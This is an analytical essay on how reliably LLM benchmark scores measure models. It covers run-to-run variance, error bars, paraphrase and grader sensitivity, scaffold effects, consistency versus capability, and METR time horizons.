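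Decoding, the way the software picks tokens, explains part of this stability, because Bhat and colleagues used temperature 0. But half of the SWE-bench configurations also used temperature 0 and still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Output length probably matters more. Bhat and colleagues switched off written reasoning, and many of their tasks need only a short answer. DeepSWE-preview's median first difference at token 56 corresponds to about a 1.2 percent chance of a difference at each token, if that chance is constant. At that rate, two runs would agree on a three-token answer about 96 percent of the time, but almost never on 1,000 tokens. An agent's first difference can also change which files it opens and what it reads next, whereas a multiple-choice answer ends before a difference can grow.

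Benchmark scores also vary less between runs when there are more tasks. If the average run-to-run variance per task stays the same, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard deviation of the benchmark score. Only the average becomes more stable, so someone who gives the system a single task doesn't benefit.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino also report highly reproducible scores in *DERELAB* (2026), but each of their runs used new questions. They tested whether models revise a conclusion when new facts contradict it. They ran eight models with 20 seeds, and each seed generated 30 new conversations. The standard deviations were 2.4 to 5.4 points, mostly larger than for the SWE-bench reruns. The change in questions alone could explain most of that spread. On one type of test, Qwen3-32B gave roughly 380 answers per seed. If those answers were independent, the standard deviation would be about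 2.3 points, and the actual figure was 2.5.

Sadhu and colleagues base their conclusion on an intraclass correlation of 0.949, so about 95 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between models and test types, and about 5 percent from differences between seeds. The correlation is high largely because the average scores varied so widely, from 47 to 93 percent. The same seed variation could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores were two points apart.

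### Why an error bar is not a measure of spread

*SpaceAct* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about space and time, reports Gemini 4 Argon's score as 48.9 ± 1.98. The three runs scored 45.8, 52.6 and 48.4, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The 1.98 is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It measures how far the average of three runs is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. With 100 runs, the standard error would shrink to about 0.3, but a single run would still typically differ from the mean by about 3.4 points. The comparison covers only the tasks that every model finished, leaving out two groups of tasks on which some of Claude Opus 5.5's runs were never completed.

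Testers can also calculate an error bar from one run of a pass/fail benchmark. The standard error is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *m* is the mean score and *n* is the number of tasks. A score of 80 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points, and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on each side of the score. The formula uses only the mean and the number of tasks, so Systems A, B and C get the same error bar even though they fail in different ways.

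Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a framework that separates them. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and the aim is to estimate the mean score on that larger set. The estimate can be off because the sample contains unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the system was lucky or unlucky on the tasks it got. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each,

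$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\text{variance of } p}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{nk}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For System C with 100 tasks and 10 runs, the variance is 0.06/100 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.0007, so the standard error is about 2.6 points.

| Standard error with 100 tasks (points) | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per task | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
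| 10 runs per task | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited runs per task | 0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Repeating the tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty about System B, which is entirely about whether these 100 tasks are typical. A tester who treated the 1,000 results as independent would get a standard error of 1.3 points for all three systems, which is correct only for System A. One who calculated it from the ten benchmark scores would get zero for System B, since it scores exactly 80 every time. Zero is correct only if those 100 tasks are the only ones that matter. Miller recommends averaging the results for each task first and then calculating the standard error across the task averages. Similarly, the nine runs that can detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified don't establish that the difference would hold on other software problems.

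The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of attempts between new tasks and repeats. If *nk* stays the same, the second term doesn't change, while the first shrinks as *n* grows. New tasks are therefore better than repeats for estimating the mean, unless every task has the same success rate. But a tester who never repeats a task can't measure the run-to-run variance, and so can't tell how consistent the system is. Repeats also have diminishing returns. In an example by Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per task instead of one cut the variance of the mean by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

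Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. If the questions are true or false, the model answers in a single token, and its success rates are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature 0 every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The model is now like System B, and more runs can no longer reduce the uncertainty. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean, so the tester measures a different system from the one people will use. DeepSWE-preview's average in the nano-agent scaffold was 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

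Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller calculated the standard error for a model's score on DROP, a reading test of this kind. It was 0.44 points when the calculation ignored the groups and 1.34 when it allowed for them.

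When two models take the same test, a tester can get a more precise comparison by subtracting their scores question by question. Questions that are hard for both models then add less noise to the difference. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Even then, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no run-to-run variance, the test needs about 727 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. (Miller gives a reduction of a third and 969 questions for this example, but the paper's own formulas lead to a half and 727.)

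### Small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object to it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred, where they found that the intervals are usually far too narrow.

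The problem is clearest with a perfect score. If a system passes all 20 tasks of a small benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0 and an interval from 100 to 100 percent. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. It gives the same interval, because every sample contains only passes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly on small benchmarks.

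Bowyer and colleagues recommend frequentist methods designed for small samples or Bayesian credible intervals. The Wilson interval, a standard example of the first kind, covers the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent. A simple Bayesian calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely before the test gives almost the same interval, so a system with a perfect score could still fail about one task in six. With 2,000 passes out of 2,000, the Wilson interval starts at 99.8 percent, and the choice of method hardly matters. These simple versions of both methods assume that the tasks are independent, so if the 20 tasks are all variations on one problem, the lower limit of 84 percent is too high.

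## How much does a score change when the wording or the setup changes?

A rerun keeps the questions and the software the same, but both vary in ordinary use. People who want the same thing usually ask for it in different words, and companies that use the same model build different software around it.

### How a paraphrase test works

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In a paraphrase test, the tester gives the model several versions of a prompt that should all have the same answer and compares the results. The versions can differ in the question itself or in the template, which is the instructions and layout around every question. For example, one template might label the answer options with letters and another with numbers.

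Language models write most of the variants, because benchmarks often contain thousands of questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, which people then reviewed and revised. Simple programs can make cruder changes, such as misspelling words.

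The tester also has to check that the variants mean the same thing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it found a fault in only five. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94 percent of it.

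That rule doesn't work for tasks without a correct answer. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models described an alien creature, and the score was the number of features, out of ten, that differed in kind from those of Earth animals. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings. Each rewording had only ten outputs per model, but if outputs vary as much as they did under the original wording, the standard error of each average is about 0.3. The differences are therefore unlikely to be luck, and more plausibly arise because the wordings differ in meaning. All ten models scored higher when the prompt asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" than when it asked for a "creature" on "an alien planet", and an organism can be a microbe or a plant.

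Testers usually compute the standard deviation of the benchmark score across wordings, the correlation between the rankings of models under different wordings, or the share of questions on which a model gets the same result under every wording. One measure can show no change when another does. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under one wording. Under a second wording, it gets ten of those wrong but ten of the others right. Its score is 80 both times, so the standard deviation is zero, but its results have changed on a fifth of the questions.

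### Early findings

In early studies, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could move accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models (both described in *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026).

Cao and colleagues measured worst-case performance across different wordings of the same query. Their score estimates how likely a grader is to prefer a model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, so 0.5 means the grader is equally likely to prefer either. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 0.094 with the lowest-scoring wording of each query and 0.549 with the highest-scoring.

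Those two numbers come from picking the worst and best of the eleven wordings (the original and ten paraphrases) separately for each query, so no single pair of prompts produced them. Picking extremes also creates a gap by chance. Even if wording had no effect on System A, its worst result over eleven attempts per task would average 0.09 and its best 1.00.

Luck may well have contributed here, because the seven models barely agreed on which wordings were bad. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven random rankings would give about 0.14. Either the models do badly on different wordings or the rankings are mostly noise. Testing each wording several times would help to show which.

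### Do models change their answers, or do testers misread them?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from bad marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates written by GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer and ignores what the model writes. On other benchmarks, a program looks for an answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new template leads the model to phrase it differently.

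The clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the usual marking, its accuracy across templates ranged from 25 percent, the level expected from random guessing, to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Hua and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

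The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions also worked well as a grader, giving results about as steady as the model grader's.

This is good evidence that rigid marking had exaggerated how much benchmark scores move. But Hua and colleagues' own data don't support their further conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. For each benchmark, they had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73 percent of questions overall, and on only 52 percent for GPQA Diamond. On the remaining questions, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

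They also report values of 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond for Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement. For pass/fail results, 1 minus kappa is approximately the share of total variance that comes from changes within a question rather than differences between questions, so templates account for about 19 percent of the variance overall and 33 percent on GPQA Diamond.

The standard deviation is tiny despite all these changed answers because the changes cancel out in the average. Gemma-2 gets about 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, so its total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Kappa there was 0.77, so templates account for 23 percent of the variance, or about 0.021. If the changes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 questions, roughly the size of the test set, is √(0.021/1,000), or about 0.005, which matches the measured figure.

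Lunardi and colleagues found a similar amount of inconsistency when they reworded the questions and kept the template fixed. On average, the 34 models they tested gave more than one answer across six wordings to 15 to 30 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most of the models were small and are now old, and the study took the single most likely token as the answer, which is close to the marking method that Hua and colleagues criticise. The two percentages also measure different things, since a switch from one wrong answer to another counts in the first study but not in the second. Still, marking error can't explain the human labels, which also show inconsistency.

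The changes did not fully cancel in this experiment. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen the originals in training. The ranking hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark, but this is a weak test of whether rankings are stable because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 24 to 87 percent.

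### Typos, quotation marks and personas

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested a wider range of changes and included two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They misspelled words, dropped common ones such as "of", put five quotation marks before and after the prompt, told the model to adopt a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with the change in points for each alteration.

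| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 | −9.3 |
| Common words dropped | −4.6 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −6.2 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −21.6 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 | −14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 | +3.2 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do. Paraphrases barely affected the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 or Qwen3-32B. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model wrote the paraphrases, in standardised language that other models process easily. The large losses came from heavily damaged text. The default setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of a typo, a much higher rate than most people's.

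Some of the losses probably also come from how the answers are scored. The software accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a specially marked field. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33 to 11 percent. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the software could read. Failing to follow the format could matter in a product that relies on it, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to answer the question.

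Romanou and colleagues also used the law of total variance to split each model's variance, but across prompt versions instead of runs. Differences between prompt versions accounted for more than 25 percent of the variance for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. Hua and colleagues' human labels imply shares not far from these, 19 and 33 percent, but the two teams draw opposite conclusions.

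The prompt's share is an upper limit, because each version had only one run. Consider a task that a system always solves under half of the wordings and never under the others, and a second task that it solves half the time under any wording. With one run per wording, both tasks show passes and failures in about equal numbers. Only repeated runs can separate the three parts:

$$m(1-m) = \text{between-task variance} + \text{between-wording variance} + \text{run-to-run variance}.$$

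Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did repeat the runs. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. The prompt explained 36 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, the choice of model 41 percent, and chance variation between runs 11 percent. The rest came from some prompts suiting some models better. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4 percent and chance 34 percent. With only one response per prompt, a tester could easily have mistaken that chance variation for an effect of wording. Half of the prompts used different strategies, such as giving an example or asking the model to act as a creative person, so the 36 percent shouldn't be read as the effect of paraphrasing.

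A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in *Brittlebench* in 63 percent of cases, counting even swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Changes in quotation marks and blank lines affected the ranking most, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 between the rankings before and after.

### Graders are sensitive to wording too

When a model replaces rigid marking, the wording of its instructions can also vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items under pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They issued each instruction twice to measure how often a grader agreed with itself on identical instructions, and to subtract that rate from its agreement across wordings.

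Claude Haiku gave the same rating for the coherence of a summary 99.8 percent of the time when the instructions were identical, but 79.2 percent of the time when they were reworded. Across all graders that were consistent enough when the instructions were repeated unchanged, rewording reduced agreement by 18 points on coherence, 6 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on which of two responses is better, and 3 on which of two passages is more relevant. After accounting for the fact that graders from the same company tend to behave alike, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest difference Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful.

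Coherence stands out largely because graders rated it from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for small shifts. When the ratings were grouped into high and low, the loss fell from 18 to 7 points. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the remaining loss could reflect real differences in what the grader had to decide.

The paper points out a flaw in the subtraction. If a grader often disagrees with itself, rewording can lower its agreement only a little further, so noise can look like robustness. This happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside agent software that gave it 50 items at a time. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent, and the apparent effect of rewording shrank from 21 to 12 points.

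None of the 25 graders came from OpenAI. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on pairs of responses of similar quality. Switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of cases. The test covered only ten questions, so the true rate could be quite different.

None of this overturns the result for Gemma-2. The grader there was given the correct answer, which makes grading much easier than rating coherence, and a second grader, GPT-4o mini, gave almost identical averages. On open-ended work, however, using a model grader may just move the effect of wording from the question to the grading.

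### The same model in different scaffolds

The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* comes with four scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in all four and changed nothing else. One model's average score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

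These numbers are weak evidence. Each combination had 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. It is also the largest of many differences, none of which was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the scaffold explained 2.9 percent of the variance and the model 0.8 percent, and take this to suggest that the measurement method mattered more than the model. With only 180 attempts, chance alone can produce shares of one or two percent, so even that ordering is doubtful.

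A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing, and it shows why a scaffold can matter so much. Seven models had to collect records from a simulated trade-data service that returned duplicates. The original scaffold did the work that the benchmark was supposed to measure: it fetched every page, retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. All seven models submitted identical files and got a perfect score. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o got 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B got 0. The experiment covered one type of task with five seeds, but luck is unlikely to explain the identical files.

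Scores from one standard scaffold are better for comparing models, as long as the scaffold leaves the tested work to the model. A score from a scaffold adapted to one model is closer to what a developer could achieve by building software around that model.

### Which variation will users meet?

Whether this spread is a risk depends on whether the wording or setup will also vary in use. People who type their own questions into a chatbot will use many wordings and make some typos. If a model succeeds on 70 percent of the natural wordings of a question, it fails three in ten of the users who ask it, even if the benchmark average is the same for every wording. Some rewordings may also produce harmful answers that are far too rare to appear in a test with a dozen templates.

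A company that puts every request into its own fixed template, by contrast, can test several templates before release and keep the best. After release, the spread between templates no longer affects its product. The same is true of scaffolds, because a customer uses only the one that comes with the product and not the other three. The remaining risk is that a published score came from a template or scaffold unlike the company's own. Rerunning the original test will not reveal this, however many times it is done.

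Other variation exists only because of the test. Gemma-2's accuracy on school science questions fell to 25 percent because of how the software read its answers, so users would not have seen the drop. Similarly, *Brittlebench* includes a coding test in which splitting words in the prompt made models copy the broken words into their programs, which then didn't run. Few programmers would send a request in that form. A tester who counts such failures as unreliability will overstate the risk to users. Even after removing them by switching to a better grader, a tester still has to look at individual questions, because the average can stay the same while the answers change.

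## Are more capable models also more consistent?

Someone could object that spread is a temporary problem, because results will have little room to vary once models succeed almost every time. For pass/fail scores, this is partly a mathematical fact.

### What a high average guarantees

Run-to-run variance can be at most *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean score. This limit falls from 0.16 at a mean score of 80 percent to 0.0099 at 99 percent. When a tester reruns 100 tasks, the highest possible standard deviation of the score falls from 4 points to 1.

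However, the limit is highest at a mean of 50 percent, so a weak model can become less consistent as it improves. The table shows three systems, each with a success rate that is constant across tasks.

| Success rate on every task | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| pass^5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

The weakest system is as consistent as the strongest because it nearly always fails. Pass^5 counts only successes, so it rises all the way.

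Even when the mean is high, the remaining failures can all fall on the same few tasks. A system like System B with a mean of 99 percent on 1,000 tasks would fail the same ten every time, and someone whose daily work is one of those ten would never get a correct result.

A higher success rate also doesn't limit how much damage each failure does. If System E's success rate rose from 80 to 99 percent, its users would still spend ten hours per 100 runs rebuilding deleted records, far more than System D's users spend fixing formatting errors with an 80 percent success rate. People also tend to use a better system more. A company that gives the improved system twenty times as much work will see as many failures as before.

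Rabanser and colleagues answer a similar objection, that measuring reliability is redundant because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is automatically consistent. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Newer models still seem far from perfect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

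### Two years of models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Wrong keys can distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy, because a model that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident.

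Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the developer allows users to set it. The models also attempted five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and sentence fragments. In separate tests, tools failed with a probability of 0.2 or returned data in a different format. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for rule violations.

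The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency covers results, actions and the use of resources such as computing. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Models tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA.

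Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Some small models may also be consistent partly because nearly all their runs fail, like those of the 10 percent system in the table. Rabanser and colleagues give this second explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions.

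Chance may also explain some of the differences. With five runs, a task can contribute only 0.04, 0.36 or 1 to outcome consistency. If these values have a plausible standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, the standard error is about 0.08 for 26 tasks and 0.03 for 165. A gap of 0.1 between two models on *τ-bench* could therefore easily be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that better models are more consistent in one useful sense. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran six models three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work.

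| | Mean score | Passed all three runs | Difference (points) | Chance that two more runs succeed after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12.2 | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15.1 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 10.7 | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10.1 | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1 | 55% |

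The last column is the share passed in all three runs divided by the mean score. It rises with every step up in capability, so a success by a stronger model is a better sign that the model will succeed again. But the difference between the mean and the share passed in all three runs is largest for Kimi 2.5, whose mean is closest to 50 percent. This is consistent with the variance limit, which leaves the most room for inconsistency in models with scores near the middle.

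Capability doesn't determine consistency, though. On Li and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 averaged 58 and 57 percent, but their run-to-run variances imply an outcome consistency of about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and only 0.5 for Kimi-K3. Both models are newer than any that Rabanser and colleagues tested. A model that solves about half its tasks therefore doesn't necessarily have a low consistency score, and a buyer can't infer that score from the mean.

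### What did improve

Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well. They handled paraphrases less well, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the freedom GAIA's tasks allow. A model that misreads a question may run a completely different web search, whereas a customer-service request usually has few valid sequences of actions.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably, with Claude models doing particularly well. But calibration is an average. A model that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks the model gets right. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the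 newest models did worse. Even on *τ-bench*, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence ratings that were modestly useful for picking out correct results. Most other models' ratings were no better than chance.

The predictability score that enters the overall average mixes these two properties. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and result. A model whose stated confidence is always its true average success rate, *m*, gets 1 − *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.75 when *m* is 50 percent and 0.99 when it is 99 percent. Above 50 percent, better accuracy can therefore raise the score even if the model still cannot tell its successes from its failures. That makes the small improvement in overall reliability more disappointing, because accuracy alone could have produced some of it.

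The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation for all models on *τ-bench* was a wrong amount in a refund or charge, and serious violations were rare. But the severity scores look somewhat better than they should. GPT-4o rated errors from 0 to 10, with instructions that 6 to 8 meant high severity, such as exposing personal information. Rabanser and colleagues converted scores in that range to medium severity, which has half the weight.

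Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate constraint, so that a good average can't offset any decline in safety. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, and commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent of tasks, for a safety score of 0.99. The average of all four scores would be 0.8475. Without any violations it would be 0.85, and few readers would notice the difference.

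The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its safety results rely on GPT-4o, now an old model, as the judge. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that temperature 0 may make models look more reliable than they would be at a setting that maximizes accuracy. However, measured reliability can rise or fall at temperature 0. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched to temperature 0 and removed differences caused by how the server groups requests, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

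There is therefore reasonably good evidence that consistency lagged behind accuracy on these two benchmarks for models up to May 2026. It doesn't show that the same is true of later models, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the office tasks are a reason to test again.

### How long a task can a model do reliably?

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, provides a different test of whether reliability keeps up with capability. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, though the model may work much faster. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80 percent of the time.

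According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two horizons have followed very similar trends. On this test, newer models are more reliable at tasks of any given length, but people can also give them longer tasks, on which they again succeed only half the time. Users will therefore see reliability improve if they keep using AI for the same work, but may not if they keep moving to the hardest work a model can sometimes do.

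METR calculates the horizons from about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models attempt each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$\text{probability of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

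$$\text{80 percent horizon} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when the slope is 1, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. So a model with a longer 50 percent horizon than another can still have a shorter 80 percent horizon if its curve is flatter.

This happened with two models from late 2025. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, but that its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the horizons using the formula.

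| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 42 min |
| 80 percent horizon | 27 min | 32 min |
| Slope (β) | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Expected success on a 10-minute task | 88% | 92% |
| Expected success on an 8-hour task | 43% | 28% |

The two curves cross at about 46 minutes. By these estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 was the better choice for longer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for shorter ones.

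### Is the reversal real?

The evidence for a real reversal is weak. On a 27-minute task, the two models' expected success rates are 80 and 82 percent, a small difference for a test of this size. METR's range for the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also wide, at 75 to 350 minutes, and includes the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

The slope is particularly uncertain because a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, even though the change only improved the model's results.

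METR also compared several types of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best. With a shared slope, the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every model, so no reversal can occur. Until March 2026, an error in METR's calculation also made all the curves too flat, which generally lowered 80 percent horizons. The estimates for this pair predate the correction.

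Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A small change in success rate can therefore change a horizon a lot in this range, and the two 80 percent horizons, 27 and 32 minutes, are near its upper end.

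The general trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Such errors would also tend to move both models' horizons in the same direction, so they probably wouldn't explain the reversal.

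### What the horizons leave out

Time horizons don't measure run-to-run consistency, because a model can reach 50 percent the way System A does or the way System B does. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of solving each task with mixed results, run-to-run variance would be only about a third of the total. So most of the uncertainty is about whether GPT-5 can do a particular task.

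The tests are also becoming less informative for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR has since warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

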